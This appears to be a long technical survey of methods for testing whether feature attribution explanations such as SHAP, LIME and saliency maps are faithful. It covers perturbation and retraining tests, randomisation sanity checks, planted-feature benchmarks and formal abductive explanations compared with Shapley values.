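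Covering unimportant regions can also change the output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a model correctly classifies as having a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. A perturbation test would wrongly mark those patches as important. Researchers call this kind of systematic shift missingness bias.

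Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a model's accuracy can fall when altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test images, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each image with the average colour. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining 10% still contained most of the useful information, and the original model had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

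Comparing an explanation with random selections removes part of this error, since both go through the same process. Some may remain, because a solid black patch and scattered black dots can affect a model differently.

### Retraining or fine-tuning the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. The tester removes the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important from every training and test image, trains a model from scratch on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. In their experiments, three basic methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine results from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

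ROAR takes a lot of computation. The researchers generated 540 altered datasets and repeated each training run five times. ROAR also tests newly trained models rather than the one the explanation describes. If two features contain the same information, a new model can use whichever remains, so its accuracy won't fall until both are removed.

Later researchers found further distortions in ROAR. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that it leaves in place features with negative attributions, meaning those that counted against the predicted class. These features often contain plenty of information about the image, so the retrained model does well and a good explanation scores poorly. They recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them. Their fastest version retrains only the model's final layer and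 takes about a hundredth as long as full retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also favours blurry attributions. Hooker and colleagues' finding that popular methods are no better than chance is therefore less secure than it first appeared.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed with fine-tuning, a short period of extra training. The tester hides random parts of the training inputs, up to a fixed share of each, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. During the test, the tester removes a random subset of the top-ranked features, up to the same share of the input, so the copy has already been trained on inputs with similar gaps. The tester can use the same copy to compare every explanation, because the gaps in its training data don't depend on any of them.

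To check the method, Zheng and colleagues added noise to maps from GradCAM, which highlights regions of an image, in six steps from none to 100%. A good test should rank less noisy maps higher. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and −1 the exact reverse, simply removing the top-ranked pixels scored −0.81 on the image dataset CIFAR-100, while ROAR scored −0.99 and F-Fidelity 0.60. All three gave the correct order when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked pixels first.

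This check assumes that the original maps were reasonably faithful, since otherwise noise could not make them worse. The benefit also depends on the data, since simple removal already put the explanations in the right order on short film reviews. F-Fidelity requires access to the model's internal numbers, and fine-tuning may change which features the copy relies on.

### Changing what fills the gaps

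Zhu and colleagues make the altered images more realistic instead of changing the model. Their method, FUD, uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise over many small steps. The tester keeps the top-ranked pixels and fills the rest with noise. At each step, the diffusion model makes the noisy part look more like a real photograph, and the software restores the kept pixels to their original values.

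The diffusion model might paint the missing cat back in. To prevent this, FUD pushes the image away from the predicted class during the last 5% of the steps. The tester then records the classifier's score and repeats the process with fewer pixels kept.

FUD's images look more normal to a classifier. A detector of out-of-distribution inputs scored 0.90 at telling ordinary deletion and insertion images from real photographs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.69 on FUD's images. FUD also ranked the explanation methods differently. BIG, a relative of integrated gradients, was fifth on insertion and ninth on deletion but first under FUD, while ISA was tenth. Nobody knows the right order for these methods, so more realistic images don't prove that FUD's ranking is correct.

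FUD takes 0.4 to 4 seconds per image, depending on the number of steps. It also needs a diffusion model suited to the data, and Zhu and colleagues tested it only on ImageNet.

*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) replaces only the selected features' values with ones chosen to confuse the model. These come from an adversarial counterpart of the input, a copy with limited changes designed to make the model fail. Accuracy should fall quickly when the selected features are the top-ranked ones and slowly when they are the lowest-ranked.

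Hsieh and colleagues also tested the removal methods themselves. A random attribution contains no information, so removing its highest-ranked features first should, on average, have the same effect as removing its lowest-ranked features first. AIM generally came closer to this than setting features to zero or estimating them from their neighbours. AIM also ranked explanation methods most consistently across the two removal orders in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and feature type. Consistent rankings aren't necessarily accurate, though, because estimating features from their neighbours can produce them by leaving useful information in the input.

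Which explanation method came out best often depended on the removal method. The researchers compared results for six kinds of features in images, audio and brain recordings. In all six, the best explanation method under AIM differed from the best under either of the other two removal methods, which agreed with each other in four. AIM needs the model's gradients to build its replacements, so it may favour explanations that use gradients. The researchers did not try it on language models.

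Sridhar and colleagues' remedy, MCal, takes much less computation because it corrects only the model's outputs. The tester runs the model on inputs with random parts missing, then fits a linear formula that uses the resulting scores to predict the model's answer on the intact input. The corrected scores are $Wz+b$, where $z$ is the list of scores for each class. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain six numbers in total. The researchers recommend fitting a separate formula for each removal level. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations had better sufficiency after the correction. MCal needs only the scores, so it also works on models whose internals the tester can't see.

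However, the new explanations describe the model together with its correction. The correction formula also learns to restore the original answer regardless of what is missing. Even if a random gap covers the tumour itself, the target is still "tumour", so the correction could hide some of the effect the tester wants to measure.

### Comparing two removal methods with ICE

Basu and Chakraborty accept that every removal method distorts the result, so they run the same test with two methods. One deletes the unselected words, and the other replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away a label. Replacement keeps the text at its natural length, but the new words may add evidence.

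They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The four English tasks were judging short reviews of films (SST-2), judging long ones (IMDB), classifying news by topic (AG News), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (e-SNLI). One attribution method used gradients, and the other used attention, the weights a model gives to different words as it combines information from a text. They compared the top 20% of words from each explanation with 50 random selections.

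The table gives the win rates of the attention explanations on two of the tasks.

| Model | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, replacement | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| LFM2 | 66.6% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 86.4% | 42.6% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 85.2% | 74.0% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3% | 77.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
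| Mistral | 71.1% | 67.5% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek | 63.7% | 65.5% | 84.6% | 80.5% |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, the same attributions look highly faithful under deletion and worse than random under replacement. This case is extreme, as the median gap across the 21 pairs of model and short-text task was 1.7 percentage points. On the long reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, possibly because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very strange text. The evidence for faithfulness is stronger when both methods give a high win rate, as they do for Qwen.

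Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%, meaning they beat random selections less than half the time. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. In the film review above, the gradient explanation highlighted "a" and "movie" and lost to every random selection, which a raw sufficiency score would not have shown. Still, most of the 18 were close to chance, and only two were below 40%. ICE counts a tie as a loss, so even an explanation with no information would average slightly under 50%.

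Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether more faithful explanations contained more of the words that human annotators had marked as important. For three models on e-SNLI, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.03, and none differed significantly from zero. In this test, agreement with the annotators did not indicate whether an explanation was faithful.

It isn't clear how far the results apply to larger models. The researchers have not validated ICE on models with 70 billion parameters or more, where 50 extra comparisons per explanation would take a lot of computation. The smallest model, GPT-2, answered only about a third of the e-SNLI questions correctly, which is no better than guessing among three options. Its gradient win rate on e-SNLI was also unstable, ranging from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on the wording of the prompt. These percentages are a poor guide to what a tester would find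 on a more capable model. The finding that the removal method can reverse a conclusion is more likely to hold for such models, since Hsieh and colleagues found the same with other kinds of models and data.

### Metamorphic tests

Software engineers use metamorphic tests when they don't know the correct result but know how results should relate. For example, a tester who doesn't know the shortest route between two towns can still check that adding a road never makes the route longer.

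In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) apply this idea to explanations. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict wine quality ratings. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then shifted features by a fixed amount and checked whether SHAP and LIME attributions satisfied five relations. The table shows how often each relation failed.

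| Relation that should hold | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest-ranked feature affects the prediction more than the lowest-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models with different top features each respond more strongly to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
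| Changing a low-ranked feature has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features affect the prediction in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both tools usually distinguished the most important feature from the least important, but the size of an attribution poorly predicted the size of the effect. Models had different top features in at most 12% of pairs, and those differences rarely matched real differences in how the models behaved. With LIME, the wine models almost always had the same top feature. Either that feature dominates or LIME fails to show differences between the models, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

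A failed relation doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because the attribution and the test can measure different things. In the earlier one-feature example, integrated gradients gives the feature full credit even though a small shift doesn't change the output. Shifting a feature can also produce an out-of-distribution input. Spieker and colleagues also checked only 50 test cases.

### What a tester must report

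Researchers have to describe the removal method in enough detail for others to repeat it, including what filled the gaps and whether the model received further training. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted words from short film reviews, GPT-2's attention explanations had a win rate of 59.8%. The rate fell to 12.9% when they replaced the words with a marker for unknown words. Testing two methods, as *READ* also does, shows whether the conclusion depends on the removal method.

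The number of features selected matters just as much. In German texts, GPT-2's gradient explanations scored higher than its attention explanations (54.5% to 47.2%) when each selected 10% of the words. When each selected 50%, the attention explanations scored higher (66.6% to 42.0%). A tester who reports results for only one percentage should explain why it suits the explanation's purpose.

A report also needs a baseline, normally random selections of the same size. For images, Hooker and colleagues added an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using the model. If an explanation does no better than this filter, it may be describing the picture rather than the model.

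The tester should report the number of inputs and random selections, along with a margin of uncertainty. For Llama-3.2's win rate of 86.4%, the 95% confidence interval was 82.1% to 90.7%, which reflects only the choice of texts. The same attributions scored 42.6% under replacement, far outside that range, so a narrow interval from one removal method can give false confidence. If the test involves retraining or fine-tuning, the tester should also repeat it with several seeds, because each training run produces a slightly different model.

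## Testing explanation tools on models whose workings are known

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary model, so testers can't check the result of a perturbation test. They can avoid this problem by setting up a model so that they know part of the correct explanation in advance. In a randomisation check, they erase what a model has learned, which should change its explanations. In a planted-feature test, they train a model that can succeed only by using features they have chosen, so its explanations should identify those features.

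### Randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced randomisation checks for saliency maps, which are feature attributions in the form of pictures. One check concerns the model's internal numbers, called weights:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
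3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how closely each new map resembles the original.

Randomizing all of a network's weights erases everything it learned. If the explanation map still looks like the original map afterward, the original probably didn't reflect what the network had learned.

The other check is to shuffle the labels in the training data, so that they no longer relate to the images, and train a second model until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This model can only guess on new images. If an explanation method gives much the same maps for this model and the original, it can't be describing how images relate to their correct labels.

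Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight check on a network for ImageNet photographs, and both checks on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the output changes with each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Gradients at a late layer, which highlight broad regions | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
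| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by pixel values, or by their distance from a baseline | Mixed |

In the mixed cases, the outline of the object stayed visible after many layers had become random, but the signs of the attributions changed almost at once. The outline stayed because these methods multiply the gradient by the input. A handwritten digit has a background of zeros, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit shows up even if the gradients are noise. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use the model.

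### Disputes over the early results

A random network and a trained one can produce similar maps for reasons unrelated to the explanation method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so similar maps would be correct for both. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the tester uses.

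They therefore designed tasks on which trained and random networks should differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One model learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each picture paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on these tasks, and the maps highlighted the relevant object.

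The evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a model has learned. The original failure still matters in practice, because if a method gives the same map for trained and untrained networks on ordinary photographs, users can't learn anything about the effect of training from its maps of those photographs.

The results for images also did not carry over to text. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) applied integrated gradients to a language model that classified film reviews. After randomisation, the explanations no longer resembled the originals. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the attributions across the list to get one per word. Positive and negative values largely cancelled out, so little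 of the input's own pattern was left. On images, leaving out the multiplication by the input roughly halved the similarity that remained after randomisation. The researchers averaged over only ten examples, but their advice to compare explanations with and without the multiplication is easy to follow.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in how the checks measure similarity. A common measure is the structural similarity index, which multiplies two factors. One of them is

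$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get a factor of about 0.5, while two maps of unrelated noise get about 0. Since the check rewards low similarity, pure noise gets an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

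Randomising a model from the top layer down also leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a plain stretch of lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful explanation should assign the lake no importance before or after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should have changed little.

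These flaws help explain a conflict between tests. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods in the randomisation check but better at finding regions that, when blurred, lowered the model's score. Blurring has its own problems, so these results don't prove which ranking is right. Binder and colleagues conclude that testers should use randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass.

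### Revised checks

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes for the weight check, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT (sMPRT), reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging each explanation over about 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing maps. It also randomises the network from the bottom up.

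Efficient MPRT (eMPRT) does not compare maps at all. It measures how much more disordered an explanation becomes when the whole model is random:

$$\text{eMPRT}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original explanation, $\hat e$ is the explanation of the random model, and $p_i$ is the share of attribution values that fall in the $i$-th of a set of equal ranges. For example, if the values are split evenly between two ranges before randomisation and four after, $\xi$ doubles from $\log 2$ to $\log 4$ and the score is 1. A higher score is better. This version needs only two explanations per input, but the user has to choose the number of ranges.

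The repairs changed how explanation methods ranked. Under eMPRT, Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods that had beaten it in 2018. Hedström and colleagues also measured each test's reliability by altering inputs or models slightly, which shouldn't affect the test's results, and severely, which should. Across 16 combinations of dataset, model and explanation methods, average reliability improved modestly, from 0.61 for the original test to 0.62 for sMPRT and 0.65 for eMPRT, where 1 is perfect. In some settings, eMPRT still ranked random attributions slightly above GradCAM or SmoothGrad.

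Every method's explanations changed to some degree under randomisation, including those from Guided Backpropagation, so every method passed when the test was treated as pass-or-fail. Used that way, the test is of little help in choosing between these common methods.

### What a pass shows

Passing a randomisation check shows that an explanation is sensitive to the model, but not that it is faithful. For example, a tool could use a model's weights to seed a random-number generator and present the resulting numbers as attributions. Any change to the weights would produce new attributions, so the tool would pass, even though its output has nothing to do with how the model reaches its predictions.

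Researchers sometimes conclude too much when saliency maps pass a weight-randomization check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a new image classifier whose saliency maps changed when its weights were randomized. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the check alone can't support that conclusion.

A small change can also make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two existing methods to use the gradients for all possible labels instead of only the predicted one, and both then passed. The change may well have improved the maps, but only a different kind of test could establish that.

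### Ground truth about the world and about the model

Planting features gives the tester a ground-truth explanation to compare with the tool's output. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish ground truth about the world, which is the features that determine the correct label, from ground truth about the model, which is the features that determine the model's output, even if it has learned the wrong ones. A test of faithfulness requires ground truth about the model.

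*AGOP-IxG* (2026) generated tables with 20 features and labelled them using a formula that contained only five of those features. It then trained a neural network and scored explanations of the network against attributions calculated from the formula. The network classified 92.1% of test cases correctly, so it had learned something close to the formula, but not necessarily the formula itself. Where the network and the formula differ, a faithful explanation of the network gets a lower score.

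The gap can be much wider with photographs. Researchers often score a saliency map by how well it covers the object named in the label. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) gives the example of a model that detects baseball bats. If the model relies on the presence of a hitter and a glove, a faithful map highlights those and gets a low score, while a tool that always outlines long thin objects would get a high one. This kind of scoring therefore measures how plausible a map looks to a person, and it penalises faithful maps when the model relies on a shortcut.

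The two kinds of ground truth match more closely when every other clue is removed. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so highlighting them is an error. The match is still imperfect, because a model might recognise a triangle from a single corner, and a map highlighting only that corner would score lower for leaving out the rest.

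### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

Adding a feature that predicts the label does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) describes an early benchmark that combined objects with background scenes, on the assumption that models would rely on objects that matched the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model could do equally well from the background alone. An explanation that ignored the object would then be right, but the benchmark would mark it wrong.

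Their solution is to make the other features useless:

1. Take a dataset with two classes, such as photographs of two similar bird species.
2. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features can then expect an accuracy of at most $r$ or $1-r$, whichever is larger. With $r=0.5$, it can only guess.
3. Add a visible change, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive.
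4. Train a model and keep it only if its accuracy is well above the limit in step 2. It must be using the watermark.
5. Run the explanation tool and calculate the share of the attribution that falls in the region $R$ where the change can occur:

$$\text{Attr}(R)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}$$

With $r=0.5$ and a nearly perfect model, this share should be close to 1. The region must include every place where a change could appear, because a model can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence. For example, if positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a negative prediction may depend entirely on the empty top edge.

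Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such models with five kinds of change, including blurring, a shift in hue and a watermark. About 70 of the models exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five explanation methods consistently gave the planted region nearly all the credit. SHAP did best, giving it 69% on average, but a random map would have given it about 40%, since the region covered that share of the image on average. The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that a missing watermark had led to a negative prediction.

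Attention weights did worse. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these words. The words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention. Across 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%, still little more than if attention had been spread evenly.

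Models designed to select a rationale before classifying the text did much better, usually picking out the altered words almost perfectly. But when the reviews also contained altered words that did not predict the label, one of the two designs often selected those too.

### When a model relies on several features

Kim and colleagues built SMERF (Simulated Model Reasoning Evaluation Framework) to include reasons for a prediction that are more complicated than a single watermark. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background that can hold a letter, a large box and a small box. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 possible combinations. The researchers choose a rule, label the images by it and train a network on them. They then test the network on new images of every combination the rule covers. Some combinations differ in only one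 object, so comparing the network's predictions for them shows whether that object affects the prediction.

They used seven rules. Under a simple one, the label is positive whenever the large box is present. Under a more complex one, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter if it isn't.

Kim and colleagues scored ten explanation methods by dividing the area shared by the highlighted and correct regions by the total area the two regions cover. They counted a score above 0.5 as correct. A tool can miss this threshold even when most of the pixels it highlights are in the correct region. If it highlights 100 pixels and 60 of them fall inside a correct region of 100 pixels, the score is 60/140, or 0.43.

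Most methods did reasonably well on average under the simple rules, though all failed badly in some cases. Under the complex rules, none reached 0.5. The maps for different rules even looked alike, so a user could not have told from them which rule the network was following. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which had passed the randomisation checks in 2018, also had failures here.

### A test across images, time series and tables

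The framework that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published in September 2026 takes a different approach to ground truth. The researchers don't force the model to use a particular feature. They remove one component at a time and record how the output changes:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

where $S_j$ is the component and $g_j$ its true importance. This resembles a perturbation test, but here the researchers control how the data are made, so they can remove a component without leaving an unnatural gap.

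The image test uses silhouettes of computer-drawn birds from an existing collection called FunnyBirds. Each bird has parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the shapes of the parts determine its class. Removing a wing leaves background where the wing was. The collection's training data deliberately includes birds with missing parts, so that such pictures are familiar to the model.

For the time series, the researchers trace each silhouette's outline and record each point's distance from the centre. They remove a part from the picture, trace the outline again and compare the model's outputs. This intervention isolates the part less well, because removing a wing changes the length of the outline and can shift the points after it.

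The tables have three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive when

$$0.5\sin\tfrac{\pi x_1}{2}+0.25\sin\tfrac{\pi x_2}{2}+0.125\sin\tfrac{\pi x_3}{2}>0.6$$

A feature's true importance is the change in the model's output when its value falls by one step.

The framework takes its answers from the trained model, so the model does not need to be accurate. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for the silhouettes, 0.63 for the time series and 0.98 for the tables.

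The main score is similarity, $\sum_j\min(e_j,g_j)$, which compares an explanation's share of importance for each feature, $e_j$, with the true share, $g_j$. An explanation that matches the true shares exactly scores 1. For images and time series, the researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well an explanation separates important places from random ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

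| Method | Images, similarity | Images, AUC | Time series, similarity | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | Not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | Not tested | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | Not tested | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP (the sampling version of SHAP) | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE (averages the effects of random masks) | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | Not tested |
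| T-SHAP (SHAP for time series), fixed windows | Not tested | Not tested | 0.424 | Not tested |
| T-SHAP, selected regions | Not tested | Not tested | 0.386 | Not tested |
| LORE (derives local rules) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.784 |

No method did consistently well. On images, LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest AUC. LIME first divides a picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background, but it was poor at identifying which part of the bird mattered. A user's choice between LIME and a gradient method would therefore depend on which score they used.

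The gradient's near-perfect result on tables calls for some caution because the true importance there is almost the same quantity as the gradient. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0.2. Lowering $x_1$ by one step reduces the sum in the formula by about 0.00006, while lowering $x_2$ reduces it by about 0.0037, about 60 times as much. Measured from a baseline of zero, however, $x_1$ contributes 0.5 and $x_2$ only 0.08. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT used that baseline, so they scored lower partly because they measured a different quantity.

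Removing one part of a bird at a time also assigns no importance to interchangeable parts, just as with "good" and "great" in the film review.

The study did not vary how strongly features were correlated, so it can't show how correlation affects each method. Its closest evidence is KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 on time series, where neighbouring points are closely related. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP failed because it treats each point as independent, and that its small set of reference examples may have contributed. Neither cause seems sufficient, because LIME also altered points independently and scored 0.442, while T-SHAP used the same kind of reference set and scored about 0.4.

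### From toy models to real ones

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that a method's rank on toy models may not hold for real ones. *AttributionLab* (2023), which presents another synthetic benchmark, argues that a controlled environment allows a thorough examination before deployment, however primitive its settings look. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue more modestly that synthetic tests complement evaluations in real applications but cannot replace them.

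The evidence supports the objection about rankings. In the 2026 tests, LIME came second of the five entries on time series but last of six on tables. Rankings that change this much between two synthetic tasks could easily change again on a hospital's X-rays. No one has directly measured how much they would change, because real models don't come with correct explanations to compare against.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds in SMERF with natural ones, the pattern of results was similar but the scores were generally worse. This suggests that a method that fails on a few white shapes is unlikely to work on more complicated images, while success on the shapes is only weak evidence that a method will work on harder cases.

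Testers can also plant a known answer in realistic data. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) does this for audits that look for combinations of personal characteristics that a language model responds to in unexpected ways. The researchers take real answers from three models and rebuild them to contain no such combinations, while keeping much of their natural variation. Anything an audit method flags in the rebuilt answers is a false alarm. The researchers also plant combinations and count how many the method finds.

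Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on the same principle. Before explaining its actual model, the hypothetical lender could replace the decisions in its records with coin flips and add a column that matches them. It would train the same type of model on these records and test it on 200 others prepared the same way. A model that was guessing would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting 130 or more right, so a score that high would confirm that the model was using the new column. The planned explanation tool should then assign nearly all the importance to that column. Given the SMERF results, the lender should repeat the test with a label that depends on two columns together.

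## What can be proved about an explanation

Perturbation tests and toy models check an explanation only on particular cases, while a proof covers every input. But a proof needs a precise claim, which may differ from the one a user has in mind.

### Explanations that guarantee an output

A formal explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever the other features are. It must also be minimal, so that dropping any feature from the set loses the guarantee. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, write the guarantee for a set $S$ as

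$$\forall x:\ \bigl(x_i=v_i \text{ for every } i\in S\bigr)\Rightarrow f(x)=f(v)$$

where $v$ is the actual input. This is stricter than the *ERASER* sufficiency criterion, because it has to hold for every value the other features could take.

Suppose a lender approves an application if income is high and there is either no past default or a guarantor. An applicant has a high income, no past default and a guarantor. The minimal sufficient sets are {income, no default} and {income, guarantor}. Income alone isn't enough, because the lender would refuse her if she had a past default and no guarantor.

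A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could reverse the output if they changed. Here the contrastive sets are {income} and {no default, guarantor}. Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If they shared none, changing the contrastive set could reverse the output while the sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient set.

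To calculate the exact Shapley values for comparison, suppose each feature is equally likely to be true or false. The average outputs are then:

| Known to be true | Share of cases approved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 |
| Income | 3/4 |
| No default, guarantor, or both | 1/2 |
| Income and at least one of the others | 1 |

The values for income and for the guarantor are

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac38+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{11}{24},\qquad \phi_{\text{guarantor}}=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$$

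No default also gets 1/12. The three values add up to 5/8, the difference between approval and the average.

The Shapley values show that income accounts for most of that difference, but not that the other two features are interchangeable. The applicant might take the 1/12 to mean that losing her guarantor would hurt her application, yet removing only the guarantor changes nothing. She can see this if the lender gives her both sufficient sets, but they contain no weights and don't reflect how common each combination of features is.

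### When Shapley values credit the wrong feature

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. They argue that an explanation should not rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and they show that exact Shapley values sometimes do.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 if the second feature is 0 and 1.5 if the second feature is 1. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is 0, while the second feature's is 0.25.

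The zero comes from two effects that cancel. The model's average output is 0.75. Learning the first feature before the second raises the average by 0.25, to 1. If the second feature is learned first, the average rises to 1.25, and learning the first feature then lowers it by 0.25.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every input to all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened for only about 10% of all inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for about 0.2%. The percentages don't estimate how often SHAP misleads people in practice, because these functions are not a sample of models in use. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur with any number of yes-or-no features, and Létoffé and colleagues give examples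 with continuous models.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that these examples are artificial by reporting misleading values for publicly available classifiers too. It argues that future work should identify the models for which Shapley values are safe. Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP based on its wide use in leading journals, and reject it because popularity does not establish rigour.

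A better defence is that Shapley values measure how far knowing a feature moves the average prediction, rather than the feature's logical relevance. In the two-feature example, knowing the second feature does move the average prediction. The criticism therefore applies to people who treat a Shapley value as showing what guaranteed the output, but it does not show that the calculation is wrong.

The critics' own remedy keeps the Shapley rule. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the quantity the rule divides, normally the average output. Létoffé and colleagues replace that quantity with a score of 1 for any sufficient set of features and 0 for any other set, so a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the lending example, the corrected values are 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each of the other features. The guarantor still gets credit even though removing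 it alone changes nothing, so the correction does not solve the problem of interchangeable features.

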